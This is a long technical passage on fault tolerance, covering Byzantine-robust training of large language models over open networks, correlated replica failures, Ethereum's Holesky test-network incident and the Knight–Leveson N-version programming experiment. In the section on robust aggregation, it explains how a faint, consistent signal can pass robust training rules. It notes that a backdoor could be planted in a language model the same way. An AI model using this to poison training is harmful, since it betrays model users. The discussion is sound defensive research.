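Companies that train large models on their own machines mostly face simpler faults. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite Meta's training of Llama 3, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly because of graphics processors or memory. Operators handle these by saving the model often, replacing the broken machine and restarting. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system that automatically finds faulty machines and recovers from failures. It kept a three-month job on 9,600 processors productive 97% of the time.

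Training over the internet with volunteers' machines is closer to the Byzantine setting. *Go With The Flow* (2025) handles only crashes and calls work on training language models with Byzantine nodes non-existent. That was an overstatement, because *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) had already described training a 1.2-billion-parameter model with Gauntlet, a system for judging contributions from strangers.

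In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used Gauntlet to train a 72-billion-parameter model in a run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. A validator machine applies some of the proposed updates to the model and measures whether the model's error on a small batch of text falls. It also tests whether an update helps more on the text assigned to the participant who sent it than on other text. If it doesn't, the participant may have copied someone else's work and gets a negative score. The system then scales the selected updates so that none is unusually large, and averages them.

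The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's older Llama 2 70B, trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. Open participation therefore need not ruin a large training run, but these scores don't measure how much deliberate sabotage the checks could withstand.

Besides an honest majority, Gauntlet needs an honest validator with suitable text for its tests. Ruan and colleagues exclude such scoring methods from their analysis because these methods typically need clean data at the server, which is often unavailable. In federated learning, for instance, the server may have no patient records for testing a hospital's update.

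Agora relies on controlling which machines join. A gatekeeper checks each newcomer's software to keep out malicious versions, and the system routes work around machines that fail. Avraham and colleagues used Agora to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, which joined 669 times and left 607 times. In smaller tests, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in combining their results.

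### What robust rules let through

The strongest rules are also hard to use on large models. Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026), in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, explain that several of them require the server to find the direction in which updates vary most across all the model's parameters. This requires too much computation for a language model, so in practice these rules fall short of their theoretical guarantees. A newer rule, RandEigen, avoids this by comparing updates in randomly chosen spaces with far fewer dimensions.

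Huang and colleagues reversed the usual roles by making the server the dishonest party. Some data owners mark their text with a faint statistical pattern so they can later prove that a model was trained on it, and the server tries to remove the pattern with robust aggregation. Most of the marks that survived averaging also survived two of the older strong aggregation rules, but RandEigen removed them.

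They then designed a mark that survives RandEigen by keeping each update close to what an ordinary participant would send. The signal is small in each round but consistent, so it builds up. When 3.3% of the data carried the mark, the finished model showed a pattern that had about a 2 in 100 chance of appearing in a model that had never trained on that data. With 13.3%, the chance was about 5 in 100 billion.

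This watermark protects data owners, but a backdoor could in principle spread the same way. Robust aggregation limits how far faulty workers can push the model in each round, but a backdoor may need only a small push that hardly affects ordinary accuracy. The problem is harder when honest workers have different data, because the server must also accept unusual updates from honest workers with unusual data. Karimireddy and colleagues leave backdoors in that setting as an open problem in both of their papers.

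## When replicas share a weakness

Someone has to choose f before PBFT or a robust training rule can run. PBFT uses f only to decide how many matching messages are enough. A client accepts any result that f + 1 replicas report, even if a bug made them all report the same wrong result, because those messages look the same as correct ones. The choice of f is therefore an assumption about what makes replicas fail, and the protocol cannot check it.

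Junqueira and Marzullo, in *Synchronous Consensus for Dependent Process Failures*, describe a common way of choosing f. If each of n replicas is faulty with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at most f are faulty is

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to f,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i replicas out of n. The designer takes the smallest f for which this sum reaches the target reliability. Junqueira and Marzullo think independence is often a reasonable assumption for embedded systems built with rigorous methods. They reject it for most modern distributed systems, where computers may run the same buggy software or lose power together.

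### What a shared defect does to the numbers

In the earlier example of four replicas with f = 1 and p = 0.01, the probability of two or more independent faults is about 0.0006. If a shared defect also makes all four faulty with probability 0.001, the probability of exceeding the limit rises to about 0.0016, and the shared defect accounts for nearly two thirds of that.

Adding replicas helps only with the independent part:

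| Replicas (n) | Faults tolerated (f) | Probability of more than f faults, independent faults only | The same, with the shared defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.00003 | 0.0010 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.000002 | 0.0010 |
| 31 | 10 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0010 |

With 31 replicas, the risk from independent faults has almost disappeared. But the total risk has fallen by little more than a third, because the shared defect still affects every replica.

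A fixed failure probability such as 0.001 suits accidents better than attacks. *Solving Consensus Using Structural Failure Models*, by Warns, Freiling and Hasselbring, gives the example of the "ping of death", a network attack whose effect resembles a hardware crash. If one of several identical servers is vulnerable, they all are, and an attacker can deliberately hit them all.

### Listing the sets that may fail together

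*Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) replaces the usual threshold of f faulty servers with a list of sets of servers, called a fail-prone system. The designer assumes that at least one set on the list contains all the faulty servers. One set might hold the servers in one building, and another the servers with the same hardware and software. The usual threshold is the special case in which the list contains every set of f servers.

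At about the same time, Hirt and Maurer introduced a similar idea for multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without revealing their private data. *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-Party Computation* describes their "adversary structure" as the collection of all sets of players that can cheat together without breaking the protocol's security. An adversary structure includes every subset of each set in it, whereas a fail-prone system lists only the largest sets.

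Junqueira and Marzullo describe the same information in terms of which replicas keep working. A "survivor set" contains the replicas that still work after one of the largest fail-prone sets fails. A "core" is a group in which at least one replica always keeps working, and removing any member would end that guarantee. If at most f of n replicas can fail, every core has f + 1 members and every survivor set has n − f. Warns and colleagues proved that adversary structures, fail-prone systems, and cores and survivor sets can all express the same assumptions, so an algorithm designed for one can be translated to work with the others.

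The requirement n > 3f then becomes the condition that no three sets on the list together include every replica. The reasoning for signed data resembles the argument about PBFT's quorums. Let A, B and C be any three sets on the list. The service must keep working if every replica in A stops responding, so the replicas outside A must be able to form a quorum, and so must those outside B. These two quorums share only the replicas that are outside both A and B. If C contained all of those, every shared replica could be faulty, and the two quorums could support conflicting decisions. At least one replica must therefore lie outside all three sets. If each set has f members, n must be greater than 3f.

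Warns and colleagues cite a proof that the same condition is necessary and sufficient for Byzantine agreement in synchronous systems. Malkhi and Reiter need a stricter condition for a data store in which clients read unsigned values directly from the servers. No four sets may together include every server, because a reader must recognise the correct value from the replies alone.

### Three operating systems or four

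Suppose a flaw can corrupt every replica on one operating system, but never affects two systems at once. If the replicas run Windows, Linux and FreeBSD, the three sets that can fail together include every replica. No protocol can guarantee agreement in all three cases, however many replicas there are. With 31 replicas split 11, 10 and 10, a protocol with f = 10 tolerates the corruption of either group of 10, but not the group of 11.

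A fourth operating system solves the problem, because any three sets leave out the replicas on the remaining system. Malkhi and Reiter show that a designer can treat the replicas on each operating system as a single replica and use a protocol with f = 1.

The 31 replicas could run on four systems, with eight replicas on each of three systems and seven on the fourth. A protocol with f = 10 would then survive the loss of any one system and at least two unrelated faults. If each system has its own defect, and each defect occurs independently with probability 0.001, the probability of more than ten faults falls from 0.001 to about 0.00001. More than half of this risk comes from two systems failing at once, so the figure depends heavily on whether their defects are independent.

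Using more diverse systems can also reduce the number of replicas needed. Surviving the loss of one whole system and one replica elsewhere takes at least 16 replicas with four systems, ten with five, and seven with seven.

A list of which processes may fail together can reduce the number of replicas needed, even when the list follows no simple pattern. Junqueira and Marzullo give an example with five processes, A to E. Any two of A, B and C may fail together, but D and E may each fail only alone. A threshold design has to tolerate any two faults, which takes seven processes. With the list, five are enough because no three of its sets cover all five processes. D and E take one set each, and A, B and C take two more.

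The protocol can check neither this list nor f, and the list can be difficult to compile. Junqueira and Marzullo report that finding the smallest core from failure probabilities is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large system. The problem is easy if each replica has one relevant attribute, such as its room, and replicas with different attributes fail independently. Real replicas share rooms, software and administrators in different combinations, and the general problem with several attributes is NP-hard.

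Some dependencies also run in only one direction. Warns and colleagues, who extended the theory to cover these cases, describe clients that download and run code from a server. An attacker who takes over the server can easily take over the clients, but taking over a client doesn't give the attacker the same access to the server.

### Running different programs on each replica

Running different programs on the replicas can keep a software bug from affecting all of them. N-version programming requires paying separate teams to write these programs. *BASE*, by Rodrigues and the designers of PBFT, Castro and Liskov, instead proposed replicating a service with existing programs. Rodrigues's thesis on the same technique, *Combining Abstraction with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance*, calls it "opportunistic N-version programming".

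Existing programs may differ in ways unrelated to faults. Two file servers might store the same folder but list its files in different orders, so their replies would not match when a voter compared them. BASE hides such details behind an abstract description of the service, so that replicas running different programs can be compared and can share data. A damaged replica can therefore recover from an abstract copy of the data on the correct replicas, even if they run another program that stores the data differently.

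Using BASE costs less than commissioning new programs, but it requires several existing programs that do the same job. Replicas that all run the same agreement software still share any bugs in it. Separately written programs may also contain similar mistakes, as the Knight–Leveson experiment found.

Many operating systems already exist, so replicas can run different ones. In *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2014) examined 18 years of reports on 11 operating systems in the US National Vulnerability Database and found that several combinations shared few security flaws. They concluded that choosing systems carefully can eliminate or greatly reduce shared vulnerabilities, but warned that the database has limitations.

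These results support using diverse operating systems, but they do not establish the probability of joint failure. The database contains only reported flaws. An attacker may be able to exploit a different flaw in each of two systems, which is enough to defeat a design with f = 1 even if the systems have no flaw in common. Using different operating systems also does not protect against a wrong setting shared by the programs running on them.

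### The Holesky test network

In February 2025, a shared configuration error disrupted Holesky, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum, like Solana, weights validators' votes on blocks by their stake. A validator uses an execution client to process transactions and a consensus client to handle voting. Separate teams had written five execution clients: Geth, Nethermind, Besu, Erigon and Reth.

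Developers were testing an upgrade called Pectra on Holesky. To process deposits from new validators, each execution client needed the address of the network's deposit contract, the program on the blockchain that receives them. According to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup*, this address differs between networks, and three of the five teams had not set it correctly for Holesky. In *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports*, which collects accounts from the client teams, Geth's developers confirm that their client had no deposit address set for Holesky or Sepolia, another test network.

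EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident* explains that the affected clients used either an all-zero address or the address for Ethereum's main network. The specification was probably the common cause. ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses* reports that the Besu team found the specification gave only the main network's address.

Soon after the upgrade, a validator proposed an invalid block. Seri-Levi explains in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* that Geth, Nethermind and Besu accepted it because of the wrong address, and that a supermajority of the network was running one of these three clients. Erigon and Reth rejected it.

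ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* reports that the upgrade took effect at 21:55 UTC on 24 February. By 22:44, validators with 65% of the stake had voted for the invalid chain, just short of the two thirds needed to approve it. ChainSafe, which develops the consensus client Lodestar, had validators with about 6% of the stake, and all of them used Geth.

Some of ChainSafe's validators were offline because of an unrelated bug in Lodestar, which may have delayed approval of the invalid chain. ChainSafe fixed that bug and restarted them before it understood the problem with the execution clients, so they voted for the invalid chain too. That chain's share of the vote reached 71%, and the invalid block became "justified", the first of two steps towards becoming final. ChainSafe shut down all its validators at 23:24 to prevent the second step. The team behind Lighthouse, another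 consensus client, had already shut down its own.

The votes for the invalid chain still counted after the address was corrected. According to Seri-Levi, a Lighthouse node that is catching up follows the chain with the most votes, without checking its transactions, and ignores any chain that leaves out the latest justified block. Lighthouse nodes therefore got stuck on the invalid chain. The developers had to add an option that let operators name the bad block so their nodes would reject it.

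The valid chain did not have enough votes to finalize its blocks. Validators that had voted for the invalid chain risked a penalty if they switched. Ethereum's emergency mechanism for such cases, the "inactivity leak", gradually reduces the stake of validators that are not doing their duties. Holesky eventually finalized blocks again, but Beiko (2025) wrote in *Holesky and Hoodi Testnet Updates* that it would take about a year to remove all the validators that had left. Developers launched a new test network, Hoodi, to replace it for testing the full validator life cycle.

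A more even mix of clients would have limited the damage. ChainSafe now plans to divide its validators equally among the five execution clients. If the whole network had done so, validators running the three faulty clients would have held 60% of the stake, too little to justify the invalid block. Those running Erigon and Reth would have held only 40%, so the valid chain could not have finalized blocks either. The network would have kept safety but lost liveness until operators corrected the address.

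Another shared fault appeared on Sepolia on 5 March. In *Sepolia Pectra fork incident recap*, van der Wijden (2025) explains that Sepolia's deposit contract produced an extra record with each deposit. Geth was written to accept deposit records of 576 bytes and reported an error when it found one of 32 bytes, so validators began producing empty blocks. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) reported that the problem prevented many execution clients from including transactions. It told operators to update all five clients, including Erigon and Reth, which had been right on Holesky. It added that the fault could not occur on the main network, which has a different deposit contract.

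In the client teams' reports, Besu's developers recommend that software stop early when a setting is missing instead of falling back on a default. A client that doesn't start casts no votes, so this turns a wrong answer into a crash, which is easier to tolerate. They also suggest that execution clients work towards a shared configuration. That would stop one team from overlooking a setting that the others have, but a mistake in the shared configuration could affect all five clients.

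## The Knight–Leveson experiment

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis, of the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed N-version programming in papers published in 1977 and 1978. Copies of a program share its dormant faults, as Avižienis points out, so separate teams write the versions without consulting one another. The technique depends on the teams rarely making the same mistake. Three of Ethereum's five execution clients set the deposit address wrongly, even though separate teams wrote them.

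Avižienis wrote in 1985 that N-version programming depended on the "fundamental conjecture" that, if the programming efforts are independent, the faults left in the programs will rarely cause similar errors at the same point in two or more of them. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, object that nobody can test this conjecture because Avižienis did not say how rare such errors would be. But some engineers made the stronger assumption that the versions' failures are statistically independent, which an experiment can test.

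Several hoped-for savings depended on the same assumption. Developers could test two versions by comparing their outputs, without working out the right answers, and each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be. Someone had even suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

John Knight, of the University of Virginia, and Nancy Leveson, of the University of California, Irvine, suspected that people working separately on a hard problem tend to make the same mistakes. Earlier experiments had turned up shared faults, but their designs did not allow a statistical test of independence.

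### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, chose a small anti-missile problem from an aerospace company. The program reads up to 100 points representing radar echoes and determines whether to launch an interceptor. It checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results by rules given in the input. It must output 240 intermediate results and the launch decision.

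Students in graduate and final-year undergraduate classes wrote 27 versions in Pascal, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. They sent questions about the specification by email, and if a question exposed a flaw, every programmer received the answer. The Research Triangle Institute had already used the problem in a study with three versions, so Knight and Leveson could rewrite the specification to remove the ambiguities found in that study.

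Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. The finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Each program was tested on a different set, because a common test would have tended to remove shared faults. The students also had to use a supplied function to compare decimal numbers to limited precision, so that harmless rounding differences would not look like failures.

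Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program, which had already been tested on several million inputs. They recorded a failure if any of a version's 241 results differed from the reference, or if the program stopped with an error. The tests ran on fifteen computers between May and September 1984. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar. If such an event occurs every ten minutes, a million of them amount to about twenty years of use.

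### How often the versions failed together

Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. Most of the students had underestimated how reliable their own programs were.

The failures fell on the same inputs far too often, however:

| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
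|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |
| **Two or more** | **1,255** |

Knight and Leveson had to calculate how many such inputs to expect if the versions failed independently. For example, version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936. If their failures were independent, both would be expected to fail on about 323 × 936 / 1,000,000, or 0.3, inputs. Version 20 actually failed on all 323 inputs on which version 8 failed.

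For all 27 versions together, let p₁ to p₂₇ be their observed failure rates. Under independence, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇) ≈ 0.981165.

The probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)] ≈ 0.018708.

The probability that two or more versions fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁, or about 0.000127 (127 inputs in a million). The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* gives the same figure and also covers a 2026 repetition of the experiment with AI coding agents.

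The number of such inputs would vary a little from one set of a million to another, with a standard deviation of about 11. To measure how far the observed count K lies from the prediction, Knight and Leveson used the statistic

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

where n is the million inputs and P is the probability that two or more versions fail. A value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. They reported z = 100.51, which corresponds to a prediction nearer 126 than 127, a difference too small to matter. In Bishop's terms, the dependency factor is about ten.

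In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault they examined involved versions from both universities, which are about 3,000 miles apart. Habits that students picked up in the same class are therefore unlikely to explain these faults on their own.

### Shared faults and shared failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs. Some were slips, such as one programmer typing y[i] instead of y[j], which caused 1,297 failures. But about half of the faults involved two or more programs, and these shared faults were generally more obscure.

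Four programmers assumed that they could compare two angles by comparing their cosines, which works with unlimited precision. But the cosines of 0° and 0.1° differ by less than two millionths, so a limited-precision comparison can treat two different angles as equal. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions.

Another shared fault concerned three points on a straight line. A program can detect this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180° if that point lies between the other two and 0° if it lies at an end. More than one programmer checked for only one of these cases. The omission caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, because the surrounding algorithms were different. The first version also failed on all 37 inputs that caused the second to fail.

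Knight and Leveson attribute both faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification. Having the programmers work separately could not fill those gaps.

Versions that share a mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine fault made more than one version fail on the same input in only eight of the million tests. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures back to the code and found that apparently different logical errors also caused correlated failures. Certain special inputs were difficult for several parts of the solution, so two programmers could make errors in different parts and both programs would fail. Eckhardt and Lee had already built a probability model on the idea that some inputs are harder than others.

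Testing may also increase the proportion of shared faults among those that remain. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests catch one-off slips more easily than common misconceptions. They could not tell from their data whether this effect or the difficulty of the problem mattered more.

### What Knight and Leveson concluded

Knight and Leveson concluded that the assumption of independent failures did not hold for this particular problem. They did not know whether the result would extend to other programs, and they said it did not mean that N-version programming does not work. A system might still reach its required reliability with more versions, if its designers account for coincident failures when calculating how many it needs.

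In a preprint of the paper, Knight and Leveson advised against using N-version programming in crucial systems until more evidence was available. In the published version, they limited that advice to systems whose reliability analysis assumes that versions fail independently.

American regulators require that critical airliner systems almost never fail, which in practice means no more than one failure in a billion flight hours. In a later, sharper reply to critics, Knight and Leveson wrote that nobody had shown N-version programming could guarantee this, and that relying on it to do so where lives were at stake raised ethical questions.

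### The dispute over method

Most of the criticism came from Avižienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson answered it publicly nearly five years after they first presented their results, quoting each objection in turn.

Avižienis believed that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. He described the programming in the experiment as casual, and Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson had imposed no development standards. Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed Avižienis's published definition, under which N-version programming means writing N versions independently. They added that their programs were better than the UCLA programs with published failure rates. Kelly's 18 programs had failed on 27% of their inputs on average, although Knight and Leveson conceded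 that those inputs may have been unusually difficult.

The critics also pointed to a newer UCLA study, in which teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. Testers removed 82 faults from the six versions before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Avižienis and Lyu presented this as a different result from Knight and Leveson's, but it is a count of faults, whereas a voter compares outputs. The cosine fault and the work by Brilliant and colleagues both illustrate that versions with identical faults may seldom fail on the same inputs, while those with different faults may often do so. The UCLA team had not published failure rates or tested for independence, so its study could not settle the matter.

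Avižienis and Lyu compared their 64-page specification with Knight and Leveson's six pages and argued that a larger problem leaves more room for programmers to differ. Knight and Leveson replied that both problems were tiny by industrial standards, and that their specification was short because it left out how to solve the problem, whereas UCLA's prescribed algorithms and intermediate values. This is a strong reply, because instructions about method push programmers towards the same design. Using a voter that checks intermediate results also restricts how much the versions can differ, because every version must produce those results.

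Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for software on which lives depend. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures fell short of that standard. They explained that the students had already tested their programs and that the 200 cases were used only to exclude unsuitable versions. More tests would have removed some of the faults that the experiment was meant to study. They also cited Timothy Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight versions, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. That result casts doubt on the critics' expectation but does not refute it, since nobody had run a controlled comparison of development methods.

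The choice of programmers was open to criticism. UCLA had paid research assistants to work in pairs for twelve weeks over the summer, while Knight and Leveson's students each worked alone on a class project. Knight and Leveson saw no reason why pay or the time of year should make similar errors less likely, and noted that all these experiments used students. Professionals might do better, but they might also make more uniform mistakes. An Irvine programmer with more than ten years' experience wrote a program with faults that caused failures correlated with those in the program of a Virginia student with no experience.

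Joseph also disputed the definition of failure. Knight and Leveson counted a three-version system as failing whenever two versions failed, even if their wrong answers differed. Joseph argued that such a system produces a wrong result only if the wrong answers are similar enough to form a majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer when one is required has also failed.

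Both definitions are useful, and they differ much like safety and liveness. If two programs controlling an Airbus A310's flaps disagree, the system disconnects and the crew can land by backup procedures. Other systems have no such safe state. Joseph's definition would not have changed the finding about independence, however, because that finding concerns how often the programs fail together, not how a voter responds.

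Two other criticisms of the voting were weaker. Kelly thought it extreme to compare all the outputs as a single block, but researchers at Virginia got identical results when they repeated the vote on each output separately. Avižienis and Lyu wrote that the experiment used only one yes-or-no value to detect failures, but it used all 241 outputs.

### NASA's twenty versions

NASA ran a larger project that involved people from both sides of the dispute. Knight and Kelly both co-wrote its main report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan et al., 1991). Sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified 20 versions of an aerospace program. It processed data from a navigation unit with spare sensors, worked out which sensors had failed and estimated the craft's acceleration.

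Twenty teams of two wrote the versions under controlled conditions. *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance* reproduces the more than 200 questions they submitted about the specification. Over about 921,000 inputs, the versions failed at an average rate of 0.006, and their failures were again not independent. Knight and Leveson believe this confirms their result, and say the development method is closely related to the one used in UCLA's flight-control study.

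*Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation* (Walker and Caglayan, 1991) examined the mistakes. In one part of the task, the software compared measurements between each pair of four sensor faces, six comparisons in all. If one face is faulty, the three comparisons involving it should fail. Five versions, from three universities, went wrong when four comparisons failed, generally because their programmers had assumed this would never happen.

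The five programs did not all fail in the same way. One reported that the whole unit had failed, one reported no fault, and another searched for the faulty face but checked only some of the possibilities. A voter would not necessarily have found a false majority among them, which is the distinction Joseph had in mind, but it would still have had too few correct answers if these versions made up most of the system. Like Brilliant and colleagues, Walker and Caglayan found coincident failures from conceptually unrelated errors.

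Some evidence supports the critics on testing. In a set of 20 versions, *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* identified 61 distinct faults, of which fewer than 12% showed any positive correlation. Shared faults affected up to 14 versions each, but most were trivial and proper testing would have caught them easily. Only two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification. Better testing and a clearer specification might therefore have removed much of the overlap in that set, although Shimeall and Leveson's testing did not remove it in theirs.

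### How much voting still helped

Majority voting still reduced failures in the 1986 experiment, but correlated failures made it less effective. The average failure probability was about 0.0007 for a single version and about 0.00004 for a majority vote among three. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated more precise averages over all possible triples, which give a 19-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, with the same failure counts, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

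Individual triples vary widely around these averages. A triple that contains two of the six perfect versions never fails on the test inputs. One that contains versions 8 and 20 fails on at least 323 inputs, so it is no more reliable than version 8 alone. Eight of the 27 versions, including the six perfect ones, are each more reliable than the average triple.

A developer who can afford three ordinary versions might therefore spend the money on one very good version instead. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, concluded that several diverse versions are more reliable than one good one and worth the cost in the long run, especially where failure is expensive. According to Littlewood and colleagues' summary of his argument, voting among ordinary versions reduces failures more than applying state-of-the-art methods to a single version does, and the advantage grows as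 the required reliability rises.

Littlewood and colleagues tested the last part of this claim. To imitate a better development process, they removed the least reliable versions from Knight and Leveson's data. The benefit from voting first fell from 19-fold to 7-fold, with four versions removed, then rose to 59-fold with ten removed. When they removed the best versions instead, the benefit fell from 15-fold to around 8-fold for most of the removals. They took this as broadly supporting Hatton.

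The NASA data showed a different pattern. The programs had run under six conditions, which differed in the sensor failures being simulated:

| Average failure probability of one version | Average failure probability of a majority of three | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000038 | 0.000018 | 2-fold |
| 0.000073 | 0.000017 | 4-fold |
| 0.000083 | 0.000017 | 5-fold |
| 0.000472 | 0.00014 | 3-fold |
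| 0.006387 | 0.0001 | 64-fold |
| 0.028928 | 0.0024 | 12-fold |

Here voting helped least where the versions were already most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues accept that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. Their preliminary modelling suggested that dependence between versions could rise or fall as the versions improved. A developer therefore cannot assume that three versions will always be better value.

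In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Hatton. According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Sha asked how best to use a fixed amount of development time and money, and almost always favoured one reliable program over three with a vote. The choice depends on how much more reliable a single program becomes when all the extra effort goes into it. Knight and Leveson's experiment did not measure this. According to Knight and Leveson, Shimeall and Leveson's study was the only university experiment up to then that had compared N-version programming with other ways of spending the money.

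## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Shared mistakes explain only some of the coincident failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Eckhardt and Lee had already shown in 1985 that failures coincide whenever some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, even if the teams have no contact.

### The difficulty function

Teams could write many different programs from one specification, some of them more likely than others. Building a version amounts to drawing one of these programs at random. The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a randomly drawn version fails on input x. If a tenth of versions would mishandle leap days, θ(x) is 0.1 for any x that involves one. The function depends on both the problem and how the teams work, so a different programming language or better training would change it.

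Inputs also arrive at random. Let E[θ(X)] be the average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs in use. This is the probability that a random version fails on a random input.

Now suppose two teams work in complete isolation, so that their versions are two independent draws. On a given input x, each version fails with probability θ(x), and both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

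P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X)).

The last step follows because variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. The first term is the joint failure rate that independence predicts. The second measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

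The versions fail independently on any given input, but their failures are correlated across inputs because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails, the input is probably hard, so the other version is more likely to fail too. Similarly, two pupils who sit an exam in separate rooms tend to miss the same questions because those questions are hard.

Suppose θ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. A single version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together with probability 0.000001. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, a hundred times higher. If one version fails, the input must be in that 1%, so the other version fails with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001.

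For a majority vote among three versions, the formula for triple modular redundancy applies separately to each input, with θ(x) in place of p. In this example the vote fails with probability

0.01 × (3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³) = 0.00028.

Voting therefore makes the system about 3.6 times as reliable as one version. If the versions failed independently, it would be more than 300 times as reliable. The table shows other ways of spreading the same average failure rate over the inputs.

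| Difficulty | One version fails | Two versions both fail | A majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 on every input | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |
| 0.01 on 10% of inputs | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 on 1% of inputs | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00028 |
| 0.6 on one input in 600 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.00108 |
| 1 on 0.1% of inputs | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

In the second row, no input causes more than one version in a hundred to fail, yet joint failures are ten times as frequent as they would be if the versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee warn against taking low difficulty as a sign of independence, because independence depends on how much difficulty varies from input to input.

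They also calculated how many versions a very reliable system would need. In their example, all versions are correct on about 99% of inputs, and a tenth of versions fail on the hardest inputs. A single version fails with probability 0.0002. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the probability of failure below one in a billion. Because some inputs are harder than others, reaching that level takes 17 versions.

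### When voting makes matters worse

In the fourth row of the table, voting is less reliable than using a single version. On an input that 60% of versions get wrong, the correct versions are usually in the minority. Three versions fail to produce a correct majority on such an input with probability 0.648, and five with probability 0.683. This probability approaches 1 as the number of versions grows.

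Eckhardt and Lee proved that if θ never exceeds one half, voting does at least as well as a single version, on average. If θ exceeds one half on some inputs, voting may still help overall, because it reduces failures on the others. Adding versions can then lower the overall failure rate at first and raise it later. In one of their examples seven versions were best, because further versions prevented few additional failures on the easier inputs and kept adding failures on the hardest ones.

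### Two methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed each version to come from a different method, such as another programming language or testing procedure. Each method has its own difficulty function. If one version comes from method A and the other from method B,

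P(both fail) = E[θ_A(X)θ_B(X)] = E[θ_A(X)] × E[θ_B(X)] + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X)).

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard under both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard under one tend to be easy under the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two versions may fail together less often than independence predicts.

For example, suppose language A makes it easy to exceed the largest number a variable can hold, while language B makes rounding errors likely. Suppose also that 1% of inputs involve very large numbers and another 1% need precise rounding. Versions written in A fail on 9% of the first group and 1% of the second, and versions written in B do the reverse. Each version then fails on 0.1% of all inputs.

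| Languages of the two versions | Both fail |
|---|---|
| A and A | 0.000082 |
| B and B | 0.000082 |
| A and B | 0.000018 |

Mixing the languages makes joint failure less than a quarter as likely. Joint failure is still 18 times as likely as it would be if the versions failed independently, because both groups of inputs are harder than average in either language. If versions in A failed only on large numbers and versions in B failed only on rounding, a version in A would never fail together with a version in B, and the covariance would be negative.

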